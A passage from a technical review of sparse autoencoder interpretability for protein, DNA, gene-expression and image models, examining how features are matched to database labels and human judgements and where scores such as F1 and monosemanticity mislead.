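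Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, dealt with this in Boltz-2 by describing both kinds of activation with one list of features per residue. They first used a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a large table, to summarise how each residue behaves as the first and as the second member of its pairs. The encoder receives this summary along with the residue's own vector and produces the feature strengths $h_i$ for residue $i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector for each pair from the features of its two members:

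$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b.$$

This keeps the number of features manageable, but the sum limits what the features can express. For any four residues, the formula implies that

$$\hat{z}_{12} + \hat{z}_{34} = \hat{z}_{14} + \hat{z}_{32}.$$

Suppose residue 1 is bonded to residue 2, and residue 3 to residue 4. The reconstruction can't mark these two pairs as bonded without giving the same total to the two wrong pairings. PairSAE features can therefore show that a residue is bonded but not which residue it is bonded to, even though pair activations are especially suited to storing that information.

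Migliorini and colleagues scored the features with a version of Simon and Zou's procedure on complexes of proteins and small molecules. The table shows the share of concepts for which at least one feature reached an F1 of 0.5:

| Units | Recall counted per residue | Recall counted per complex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM-2-650M | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE, middle layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
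| PairSAE, late layer of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

Well-matched concepts include disulfide bonds (F1 of 0.79 per residue) and the active sites of proteases (0.93). The neurons PairSAE is compared with come from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate PairSAE's effect. Comparing it with Boltz-2's own neurons, or with an ordinary SAE on Boltz-2's residue vectors, would show how much PairSAE itself contributes. Most of the features that best predicted how tightly a small molecule binds were active on the small molecule, which had very few labels to match.

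*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied an SAE on only the residue vectors of the older Boltz-1, not the pairs. In an intruder test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given four short stretches of protein on which a feature was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. Of 141 features, 17 passed the test, which required an accuracy of at least 50%, compared with 20% for guessing.

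The test mostly measured whether a feature activates preferentially on one amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the judge, and it passed 16 of the same 17 features.

Jedryszek and Crook then checked written descriptions of the 17 features against Swiss-Prot, testing the amino acid and its context separately. Residues that bind zinc are mostly cysteines and histidines, so a plain cysteine detector would seem to match zinc binding. To rule this out, they tested whether the feature was active more often on zinc-binding cysteines and histidines than on other cysteines and histidines. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, and Swiss-Prot supported the context for 11 of the 16 descriptions where it could be tested. Four zinc features, one of which had narrowly failed the intruder test, were active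 at zinc-binding sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected under this stricter comparison. Another feature was active on 9 of the 23 copies of a three-residue motif typical of kinases, and within the proteins that contain the motif it was active only on the motif's histidine.

### What a match leaves open

A feature that matches no annotation may be noise, or it may represent biology that nobody has recorded, since databases have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional motifs contained only about 350 as of 2025. These gaps also lower the scores of good features, because a correct detection at an unlabelled site counts as a false positive.

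Simon and Zou found examples of missing labels. One feature is active on a single residue of the Nudix box, a motif in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Swiss-Prot label for this motif, and InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another feature suggests binding sites in bacterial enzymes that have no such annotation, but these predictions still need laboratory tests. The confirmed cases show that some false positives are missing labels, but they don't establish how many. To close some of the gaps, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) extended the matching to more than 20 sources of annotations and also compared the proteins' local structures.

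Several features can match one label for different reasons. Three of Simon and Zou's features match the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to these receptors. The other two respond to similar barrels in many proteins, so the label describes only some of what they detect. Another group of features shares a label for the binding site of kinases, but each feature is active on a different part of the site.

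Common labels are also easy to match. Suppose a label covers a share $p$ of all residues and a feature is active at random, but often enough to touch every labelled region. Its precision is $p$ and its recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which exceeds 0.5 as soon as the label covers more than a third of residues. Lenient counting has a similar effect for rarer labels. In the PairSAE comparison, counting recall per complex instead of per residue raised the share of concepts that ESM-2's neurons matched from 0.8% to 19.7%, without any change in the neurons. Setlur and colleagues found that when a test asks only whether a feature is active somewhere in a protein, shuffled data gives a typical F1 of about 0.5. An F1 threshold therefore needs to come with the score that chance would produce for the same label and counting rule.

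Laboratory measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on the databases being complete. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined how features that match functional labels changed when a mutation replaced one amino acid. Proteins lost more function in experiments when the mutation silenced such a feature at more positions. The SAE had not been trained on these experiments, so the matched features contain information beyond the labels.

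### Annotations computed from structure

One way to deal with incomplete databases is to compute labels for every residue. Setlur and colleagues did this for ESM-2-8M using the shape of the protein's backbone. For each residue, they took the surrounding 21 residues in a structure predicted by AlphaFold and calculated 44 numbers, including how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many contacts it makes. They then trained a classifier for each SAE feature to predict from these numbers where the feature is active. To limit the influence of large protein families, they used only one protein from each group of similar sequences.

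They compared each classifier's score with its score after shuffling the active residues within each protein 100 times, and corrected for testing thousands of features. The table shows the share of features for which each kind of annotation did significantly better than chance:

| Annotation | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone geometry | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Short sequence motifs | 69.3% | 77.6% | 77.2% |
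| Position in the chain | 62.2% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| InterPro labels, per residue | 42.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| InterPro labels, per protein | 56.1% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Any annotation | 86.5% | 93.5% | 94.6% |

These percentages are far higher than the share of features that Simon and Zou matched, but they are based on a weaker test. Setlur and colleagues point out that significance doesn't measure how well an annotation predicts a feature. Features are active on about 1% of residues, so guessing gives a score of around 0.01, and a classifier that does only slightly better can be significant. For example, the row for position shows that 79% of features at layer 4 are significantly related to where a residue lies in the chain, but it is unlikely that most of them represent position.

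The geometric classifier also has an advantage over the other methods, because it can combine 44 numbers, while a database annotation is a single label. Some of the 44 numbers describe nearby amino acids, so the result isn't purely about shape. The method is more useful for separating features that share a database label, since it can show that they are active on differently shaped parts of the same domain. It can also describe features on proteins from environmental samples, which often have no database labels.

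### Labels used during training

*ProtSAE* instead uses the labels while training the SAE. It reserves one feature for each of a chosen set of concepts and leaves the rest of the dictionary free. For each concept, a linear classifier learns from annotated proteins to predict from the activation $x$ whether the concept is present. If $w_i$ is the direction that the classifier learns for concept $i$, the reserved feature's initial strength is

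$$\hat{z}_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i.$$

The reconstruction loss can adjust the scale $r_i$ and the bias $b_i$, but not the direction $w_i$. With this setup alone, the SAE reconstructed the activation mostly from its free features. *ProtSAE* therefore raises a reserved feature to at least the average strength of the free ones whenever the classifier predicts that its concept is present. Another loss term encodes known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another.

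*ProtSAE* reports that its reserved features match their concepts better than those of ordinary SAEs and predict protein function better at every sparsity level tested. This makes them convenient for steering, but a good match no longer shows that the model organises its activations around these concepts. Each reserved feature is essentially a linear probe built into the dictionary, so it can match a concept that the model never uses.

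Gaps in the databases also do more harm in *ProtSAE* than in an ordinary SAE, because *ProtSAE* trains its classifier to treat an unlabelled concept as absent. In an ordinary SAE, a feature can still be active at a real binding site that nobody has labelled, and this apparent false positive may lead a biologist to the missing label.

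## Matching DNA and gene-expression features to annotations

Missing labels are a bigger problem for DNA than for proteins. Only 1% to 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and biologists don't know what most of the rest does, if it does anything.

Without annotations, a person can rarely name a DNA feature from its top examples, partly because DNA's alphabet is so small. Amino acids have chemical properties that hint at their roles, but each of the four DNA bases occurs in every kind of sequence and means little by itself. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with Evo 2's developers, notes in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) that even experts struggle to read DNA directly.

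Labels also vary in length. The end of an exon (a stretch of a gene that stays in the finished RNA) is one base, a binding site for a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) is about ten bases, and a prophage (a viral genome inserted into a bacterium's) can be over 40,000. Length affects the F1 score expected by chance because, as with proteins, that score rises with the share of the sequence that a label covers. Protein-coding genes cover nearly 90% of the *E. coli* genome, so a useless feature that is active everywhere would score about 0.94 as a gene detector. The same feature would score 0.0002 for a label that covers one base in 10,000.

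### The Evo 2 dictionary

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026). The SAE has 32,768 features (an expansion factor of 8), of which an average of 64 are active at each base. Half of its billion training activations came from bacteria and archaea, and half from gene-rich regions of 16 eukaryotes, including humans, rice and yeast. They trained a second SAE on only the eukaryotic data.

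Both take their input from layer 26 of 32, which is later than Goodfire usually chooses for text models. Goodfire tried several layers and picked this one because its features looked the most interesting. One explanation it offers is that choosing among four bases needs fewer layers than choosing among a text model's many tokens, so more layers are available for recognising biological patterns.

Brixi and colleagues didn't try to describe every feature. They started from known concepts and searched for features that match, a method they call contrastive feature search. In its basic form, it compares a feature's average strength inside and outside a labelled region:

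$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in C}\, z_{t,i} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{t \notin C}\, z_{t,i}.$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at base $t$, and $C$ is the set of labelled bases. The subtraction removes features that are active for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, a feature for bacterial DNA in general would be about equally active inside and outside a bacterium's genes, so its difference would be close to zero.

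For exons and introns, the score was instead the sum of a feature's activity, weighted +1 inside the label and −3 outside. This score is positive only if more than three quarters of the activity falls inside the label.

The checks differed a lot between concepts:

| Concept | Data used to choose the feature | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, RNA genes and the DNA between genes | *E. coli* genome | Average activity on each kind of region in the same genome |
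| Helices and sheets in the encoded proteins | All *E. coli* genes, with structures from AlphaFold | Average activity on each kind of structure in the same genes |
| Prophages | Regions around predicted prophages in 100 genomes | Average activity in prophages and in bacterial DNA of equal length |
| Coding regions, introns, exon starts and exon ends | 50 segments of human chromosome 1 | Precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes |
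| Frameshifts and premature stops | 100 mutated human sequences | Precision, recall and F1 on 500 other mutated sequences |
| Transcription-factor motifs | 1,000 human promoters | Similarity to a database of known motifs |

The exon and mutation features have the strongest support, because their scores come mostly from sequences that were not used to choose them. The mutation feature is also the most surprising. Cells read a coding sequence three bases at a time, so deleting one base shifts every later triplet and usually ruins the protein. Brixi and colleagues looked for features that responded to such frameshifts and to premature stop signals but not to milder mutations. They found three and studied one further. It becomes active just after the mutation, so it responds to damage in a gene rather than to any fixed sequence of bases.

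Some of the scoring rules were generous. Any activity within 100 bases after a mutation counted as a correct detection. For exon starts, Brixi and colleagues labeled the first 25 bases of the exon because the feature tended to be active there. Choosing the label to match the feature is reasonable for describing it, but raises the F1 score.

The exon and intron features also matched the structure of a woolly mammoth gene, although the mammoth genome was not in Evo 2's training data. However, Evo 2 was trained on the African elephant's genome, and the exon positions used for the mammoth also came from the elephant. The feature for human coding regions is also active on bacterial genes, which is better evidence of generality.

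Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays selected features on about 100 bacterial genomes and reports that many have very high F1 scores. Because the search for features started from concepts, these scores don't measure what share of the 32,768 features has a clear meaning.

### The prophage feature

Many bacteria keep a record of past infections in CRISPR arrays, where short pieces of mostly viral DNA, called spacers, alternate with copies of a repeated sequence. The prophage feature is active on the spacers of an *E. coli* array as well as on prophages. Brixi and colleagues tested why by editing the array:

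- When they scrambled the spacers, the feature's activity didn't change.
- When they replaced all the repeats with one scrambled sequence, the feature was no longer active on the first two spacers. Evo 2 presumably has to read the new repeat a few times before it can recognise it as one.
- When they replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence, the activity pattern disappeared.

In this array, then, the feature depends on the repeats and not on the spacers between them. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. That is plausible, but the feature could also have two unrelated triggers, prophages and regularly spaced repeats. Testing the feature on other repetitive DNA would help distinguish these explanations.

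The SAE, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, was released publicly, which has allowed other groups to test it. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature was active almost only on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in scattered places outside them. They scored detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. After they grouped its activity into regions, the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, a conventional detection tool.

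This is a good score for a single feature, but geNomad scores higher. Brixi and colleagues also used geNomad's predictions to choose the feature.

The benchmark's labels are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged outside the known prophages. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones, while 47 were or might be other kinds of mobile DNA. As with proteins, some apparent false positives are correct detections that the benchmark doesn't label, but most of the regions reviewed were not clear prophages.

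In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) searched the same dictionary for features that match antibiotic-resistance genes. The features they found were less consistent than linear probes trained on the same layer. Their method may have put the SAE at a disadvantage, because they averaged each feature's activation over the gene and up to 2,000 bases on either side, which would dilute a feature that is active only on a short part of the gene. Because they chose and displayed the features on the same data, they present them only as candidates.

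*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, takes a more automatic approach by fitting regressions between SAE features and properties such as the presence of a motif. It presents this as an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery.

### Binding sites in a small DNA model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang trained a ReLU SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA. They compared the features with transcription factor binding sites on human chromosome 14, adapting the matching procedure Simon and Zou used for proteins. Their version used a fixed activation threshold of 0.15 and labels for individual bases.

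Some features matched single bases, such as one that was active on the cytosines throughout a 500-base segment. Others matched the binding sites of particular transcription factors, including two from the zinc-finger class. Guan and colleagues plot the F1 scores but don't state them in the text. They describe precision as relatively high and recall as variable, which means that a feature is usually right when it is active but can miss many of the sites.

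The single-base features are unsurprising, since the model receives the base as its input. The binding-site features are more informative, but their labels come from JASPAR, which predicts sites by scanning the genome for short sequence patterns. Most places that fit such a pattern have no transcription factor bound to them in a given cell. A feature that matches these labels therefore shows that HyenaDNA represents the pattern, but doesn't show that it distinguishes bound sites from unbound ones. Experimental measurements of binding would test whether it does, particularly if they covered bound and unbound copies of the same pattern.

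### Models that read a cell as a list of genes

Geneformer and scGPT take gene activity as input instead of DNA sequences. Each input lists the genes that are active in one cell, with one gene per position. Geneformer receives the genes in order of activity, and scGPT receives each gene with its measured level.

Kendiukhov, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, with 32 active features per position:

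| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used for SAE training | 2,000 from a leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average explained variance | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Live features enriched for a known gene set | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The 82,525 live features in Kendiukhov's study come from 18 separate dictionaries, and the same concept can appear in several of them. The number of distinct concepts may therefore be smaller than 82,525, though he treats that total as a minimum, which gives a ratio of more than 70 concepts to each of the model's 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is 4 to 1, which is the expansion factor he chose. He reports that only 2% to 3% of features have a counterpart with a similar direction in the next layer, but this doesn't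 show that the layers represent different concepts, because a model can represent the same concept in different directions at different layers.

To interpret a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with gene sets more than chance would predict. The gene sets came from five databases of biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Suppose 200 of 20,000 genes are involved in cell division. A random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the probability of five or more is about one in a million. A feature with five such genes would therefore be enriched for cell division. He corrected for the large number of tests.

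In Geneformer, 43,241 features were enriched for at least one gene set. The top genes for one feature in the first layer include CDK1, CDC20 and other cell-division genes. Enrichment was most common in the first layer (58.6%), fell to 45.4% at layer 8 and rose to 56.2% at layer 11. Kendiukhov suggests that early layers represent molecular processes and later layers represent broader cell programs such as differentiation.

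Enrichment shows that a feature groups genes that belong together in some database, but not that the model represents why they belong together. Cells switch on the genes for cell division together, so a model can learn the group from co-occurrence alone. The group would look the same if gene A activated gene B, if B activated A, or if a third gene activated both.

Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features at layer 11, one at a time. The typical feature changed the model's output 2.36 times as much at genes in its annotated set as at other genes. Part of this difference is expected, because the annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and switching off a feature has its most direct effect where it is active. In scGPT the typical ratio was 0.98, meaning no specific effect, but this is weak evidence about scGPT because Kendiukhov hadn't kept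 the real activity levels and gave every gene a level of 1.

### The gene-silencing test

To look for knowledge of causes, Kendiukhov used an experiment in which biologists had silenced individual genes in the leukaemia cells and measured the activity of the others. If a feature represents what a transcription factor regulates, silencing that factor should change the feature. The test had three steps:

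1. He ran Geneformer on 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes and recorded the SAE features at layer 11. Of these genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of gene regulation.
2. He compared each feature's activity with its activity in untreated cells, and counted it as responding if the difference was both statistically significant and large enough.
3. For each transcription factor, he tested whether the top genes of the responding features were enriched for the factor's known targets.

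Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and an average of 2.5 features responded per gene. But the responding features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the study's 30% criterion for success.

The SAE had been trained only on leukaemia cells, which might have limited its features, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of these cells and the immune, kidney and lung cells. The best result was matches for 5 of 48 factors (10.4%), again at layer 11. None of these five was among the original three. If each factor had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect two or three matches by chance, so even the few successes may not be real.

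Kendiukhov attributes the limitation to Geneformer rather than the SAE. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that these features don't track regulation. TRRUST contains only a fraction of regulatory relationships, and some of those it lists may not operate in leukaemia cells. The test also had few chances to find a match, with only two or three responding features and 20 top genes for each. A useful control would apply the same enrichment test to the genes whose measured activity changed. If those genes also failed to match TRRUST, the test couldn't show whether Geneformer had learned regulatory relationships.

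The test's design also limits what its results can show. Regulation is a relationship between two genes, and Geneformer might compute it in its attention layers without having a feature that groups a transcription factor with its targets. The model also received cells in which the silencing had already taken effect, so a feature could respond correctly just because its genes had become less active in the input. A more direct test of causal knowledge would be to remove a transcription factor from an untreated cell's gene list and compare the model's predictions with the real experiment.

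The negative result is still useful because it shows that enrichment should be interpreted with caution. At layer 11, the atlas contains 112 significant matches between features and the target sets of transcription factors. On their own, these matches would suggest that Geneformer had learned a good deal about regulation.

### Simulated cells with known causes

An earlier paper, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024), tested SAEs on simulated data in which the true causes of gene activity were known. Hidden programs, modified by batch effects and cell type, determined the activity of each gene. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the data and then trained SAEs on the compressed representation.

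Individual SAE features almost perfectly recovered the gene activities and the modified programs that directly produced them, but none represented the original programs. Principal component analysis and two other standard methods recovered the variables about as well as the SAEs. Linear regression on the compressed representation also recovered the original programs least well, so the representation may already have lacked some of the information before the SAE was applied.

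Schuster's results are consistent with the Geneformer atlas, in which features match patterns of gene activity more closely than the regulation behind them. They also weaken the argument that a flaw in Geneformer must be the cause, since SAEs failed to isolate the original causes even in simulated data with those causes built in.

She also applied an SAE to real bone-marrow cells, using multiDGD, a model that represents each cell with only 20 numbers. The SAE had 10,000 features, of which 5,318 were live and about 186 were active in each cell. Some features matched recognisable biological processes, such as the development of red blood cells. But each cell had about nine times as many active features as numbers to reconstruct, so many different combinations of features could describe it equally well, as with the SAEs on ESM-2-8M.

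## Interpretability scores tested against people and labelled images

People can judge an image feature by eye, but not a stretch of DNA, so image encoders are a good place to check whether interpretability scores measure what they should. Most scores reflect how similar a feature's top-activating images are to each other, how well a written description predicts where the feature is active, or how closely its activity matches human labels.

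### Similarity of the strongest images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the monosemanticity score, which Simon and colleagues later applied to ESM3. They record a feature's strength on a large set of images and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A separate encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the images are. The score of feature $i$ is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight for pairs on which the feature is strongly active:

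$$\text{MS}_i = \frac{\sum_{m<n} a_m a_n s_{mn}}{\sum_{m<n} a_m a_n}.$$

Here $a_m$ is the rescaled strength on image $m$, and $s_{mn}$ is the similarity of images $m$ and $n$. Suppose a feature has strengths of 1 and 0.5 on two photographs of koalas and 0.1 on one of a lamp. If the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the lamp photograph, the score is $(0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1)/0.65 = 0.64$.

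Pach and colleagues tested the score with 71 people recruited online. In each of 1,000 questions, three people compared the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or features, and chose the set that looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring set in 82.8% of cases, with all sizes of score difference weighted equally. The majority agreed with the score 56.6% of the time, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% of the time when they differed by more than 0.8.

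The score therefore separates clearly coherent features from clearly incoherent ones. But participants only judged similarity, and only for the top 16 images. The study doesn't show that they could say what a feature represents or predict where it is active.

The comparison with CLIP's own neurons is less informative than it looks. In the April 2025 preprint of the same paper, the neurons average 0.0135 in every layer and hardly differ from one another, while the best SAEs' features average 0.23. A neuron has some value on every image, so after rescaling, nearly all pairs of images get a similar weight and the score is close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images. A neuron whose strongest images were all parrots could score almost as low. The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. The same neurons score 0.48 when a CLIP model replaces DINOv2.

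The preprint also reports how the score changes with dictionary size. These figures are for Matryoshka SAEs with about 20 active features, trained on CLIP's final output of 768 numbers:

| Dictionary size | Explained variance | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 1,536 | 71.6% | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 3,072 | 74.1% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 6,144 | 76.0% | 0.22 | 0.93 |
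| 12,288 | 77.6% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 49,152 | 78.2% | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction keeps improving as the dictionary grows, but the average score peaks at an expansion factor of 4. The number of features above any given score still rises, because the dictionary grows faster than the average score falls. The perfect score probably belongs to a feature that is active on only two nearly identical images, since its score is then just the similarity of those two images.

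### Descriptions that predict activity

A language model can read the tokens on which a text feature is active, but it can't read an image patch. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the automated description score to images by translating them into captions:

1. They trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the patches of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a transformer trained on labelled images. The photographs came from a bird dataset (CUB), an object dataset (Caltech101) and part of ImageNet.
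2. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, described the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For each of 200 features, the language model Gemma received the captions for five of the ten strongest images, along with the feature's activity in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It then wrote a one-sentence description of the feature.
4. Gemma used this description to predict the activity in each square of ten more images, five of them strong and five random, from their captions.
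5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. However, the score can be high even when the predicted values are wrong, because a correlation depends mainly on whether high and low values fall in the right places. Gemma described one feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual activity, even though it predicted 8 or 9 for several squares where the activity was 5, and 0 for several where it was 1 or 2.

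The table gives the range over three encoders and three datasets for each SAE design.

| SAE design | Active features per patch | Explained variance | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 100 | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable features. The ReLU and TopK SAEs are a weak test of this because they are barely sparse. At least three times as many features were active as there were numbers in the activation being reconstructed (384 or 768). The matching pursuit SAEs are much sparser and had the best description score in six of the nine combinations of encoder and dataset, but their scores stayed below 0.45.

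The captions may explain part of that, because LLaVA described each square without seeing the rest of the image, and many of Gemma's descriptions used generic terms. A square also covers a dozen or more patches, so averaging over it blurs any feature active on just one of them. Finally, the 200 features were those with the highest average activity, and rarer features might be easier to describe.

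To compare Gemma with people, Chiaburu and colleagues showed 21 participants images instead of captions. The test used two features from a matching pursuit SAE, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants described each feature from five images, then marked its activity as low, medium or high in every square of ten other images. For the 16 people who gave usable descriptions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma.

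Across the 14 images where the calculation was possible, Gemma's score correlated with people's at $r = 0.62$. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. A bigger limitation is that each data point is an image, so the result shows only that the same images tended to be difficult for both Gemma and people. The study had two features, and testing whether Gemma and people would also rank features similarly would take many more.

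Chiaburu and colleagues also list a score of about 0.15 for a text model, from the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and scores of 0.63 to 0.66 for the protein model ESM-2, from Gujral and colleagues. These scores don't show whether text, protein or image features are easier to describe, because the studies used different models and tasks. The text study used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to explain features, the protein study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the image study used a much smaller Gemma model that saw only captions. The text descriptions were used to predict activity on words, the protein descriptions on proteins and amino acids, and the image descriptions on squares of an image. The text score is also for the model's final layer, although SAE features had their clearest advantage over simpler methods in earlier layers.

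### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures of sparsity, reconstruction, dictionary geometry and interpretability across their 27 SAEs. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and none of these pairs included the description score or the monosemanticity score. Those two scores didn't correlate with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that an SAE is interpretable.

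That conclusion is reasonable, but part of the disagreement comes from how they calculated the scores. Their version of the monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. Suppose a feature is equally active on 10 of 1,000 images, and each pair of those 10 has a similarity of 0.8. Pach and colleagues' formula gives 0.8, while the other version gives $0.8 \times 45/499{,}500$, or 0.00007.

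The second version therefore depends heavily on how often a feature is active. For every encoder and dataset, the SAE with the fewest active features scored lowest. This dependence probably also explains why no score exceeded 0.106, and why DINOv2's raw neurons scored higher than its SAE features.

Two of the geometric measures, connectivity and coherence, also have problems. Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image. It equals 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it varies too little to correlate with much. Coherence is the highest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, so a single pair out of 75 million determines it.

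The coherence values also raise doubts about the ReLU SAEs. All six dictionaries for ViT and SigLIP have a coherence of 0.2111, although they come from two encoders and three datasets. Separately trained dictionaries are very unlikely to agree to four decimals, so the directions probably stayed at the same random starting point, or at least the two most similar ones did. If the whole dictionary hardly moved, we can learn little from these SAEs about the directions that training finds.

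### Matching several features to one label

Human labels can be used to check features without relying on another model's captions or similarities. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS vectors of CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the features with 312 attributes from CUB, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and with the 80 object categories labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

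They allowed up to three features to share a label, because an SAE can divide one concept among several features. Suppose images 1 to 6 show a striped belly, and the dictionary contains these features:

| Feature | Active on images | F1 alone | F1 together with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 | – |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The method first picks A, which has the best score on a version of F1 that favours precision. It then removes images 1 to 4 from the target and picks B, the best feature for images 5 and 6. A and B together cover all six images with one false positive. Picking the two features with the best individual scores would have combined A with C, which is active on almost the same images as A.

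A group counts as active if any of its features is active, so the method suits a concept that the SAE has split into cases, such as striped sparrows and striped woodpeckers. It doesn't suit a concept that requires two features at once, such as a feature for stripes and another for bellies.

For every SAE design, groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, but even the best groups scored well below a linear probe on the original activations. CLIP's activations therefore contain a good deal of information about these attributes that small groups of SAE features don't isolate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counts a feature as active at any strength above zero. Simon and Zou, by contrast, could choose among five thresholds for their protein features.

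Some mismatches come from faulty labels. The features matched to "orange upperparts" retrieved orange birds, but most had the orange on their underside. In another case, a bird with a visibly striped breast lacked the label for it.

### Images that differ in one attribute

A match between a feature and a label shows only that the two tend to occur together. One feature matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis pictures, at least one of which contained no visible ball.

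Klotz and colleagues therefore used the image generator FLUX.2 to change one thing in a photograph and leave the rest alone. In 2,933 image pairs, they replaced one attribute of a bird with another, for example a plain breast with a spotted one. In another 2,534 pairs, they removed one kind of object from a scene.

Their response score measures whether the matched features change in the right direction. Suppose the features for the added attribute switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, a net change of +0.35, while the features for the removed attribute switch on in 10% and off in 30%, a net change of −0.20. The score is then 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. For the scenes, where nothing is added, only the removal counts.

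In a blind check of the edits, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. The features also aren't very selective. Those matched to attributes that an edit left unchanged still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and changes in both directions largely cancel out in the response score.

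They also tested whether five scores could distinguish trained SAEs on CLIP from an untrained one with random weights:

| Score | What it measures | Did trained SAEs score clearly higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | No |
| FMS | How well a simple predictor can relate features to labels | Only on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images that are close together in CLIP stay close together in the SAE | No, the untrained SAE scored higher |
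| Label matching | Overlap between features and labels | Yes |
| Response to edits | Whether matched features change correctly | Yes, the untrained SAE scored near zero |

The failure of the monosemanticity score doesn't contradict the study by Pach and colleagues. Some images lie furthest along even a random direction in CLIP's activation space, and these may look alike. People could correctly judge such a set to be coherent even though the direction was random rather than learned. Klotz and colleagues also averaged the score over all features, which can hide a few excellent ones.

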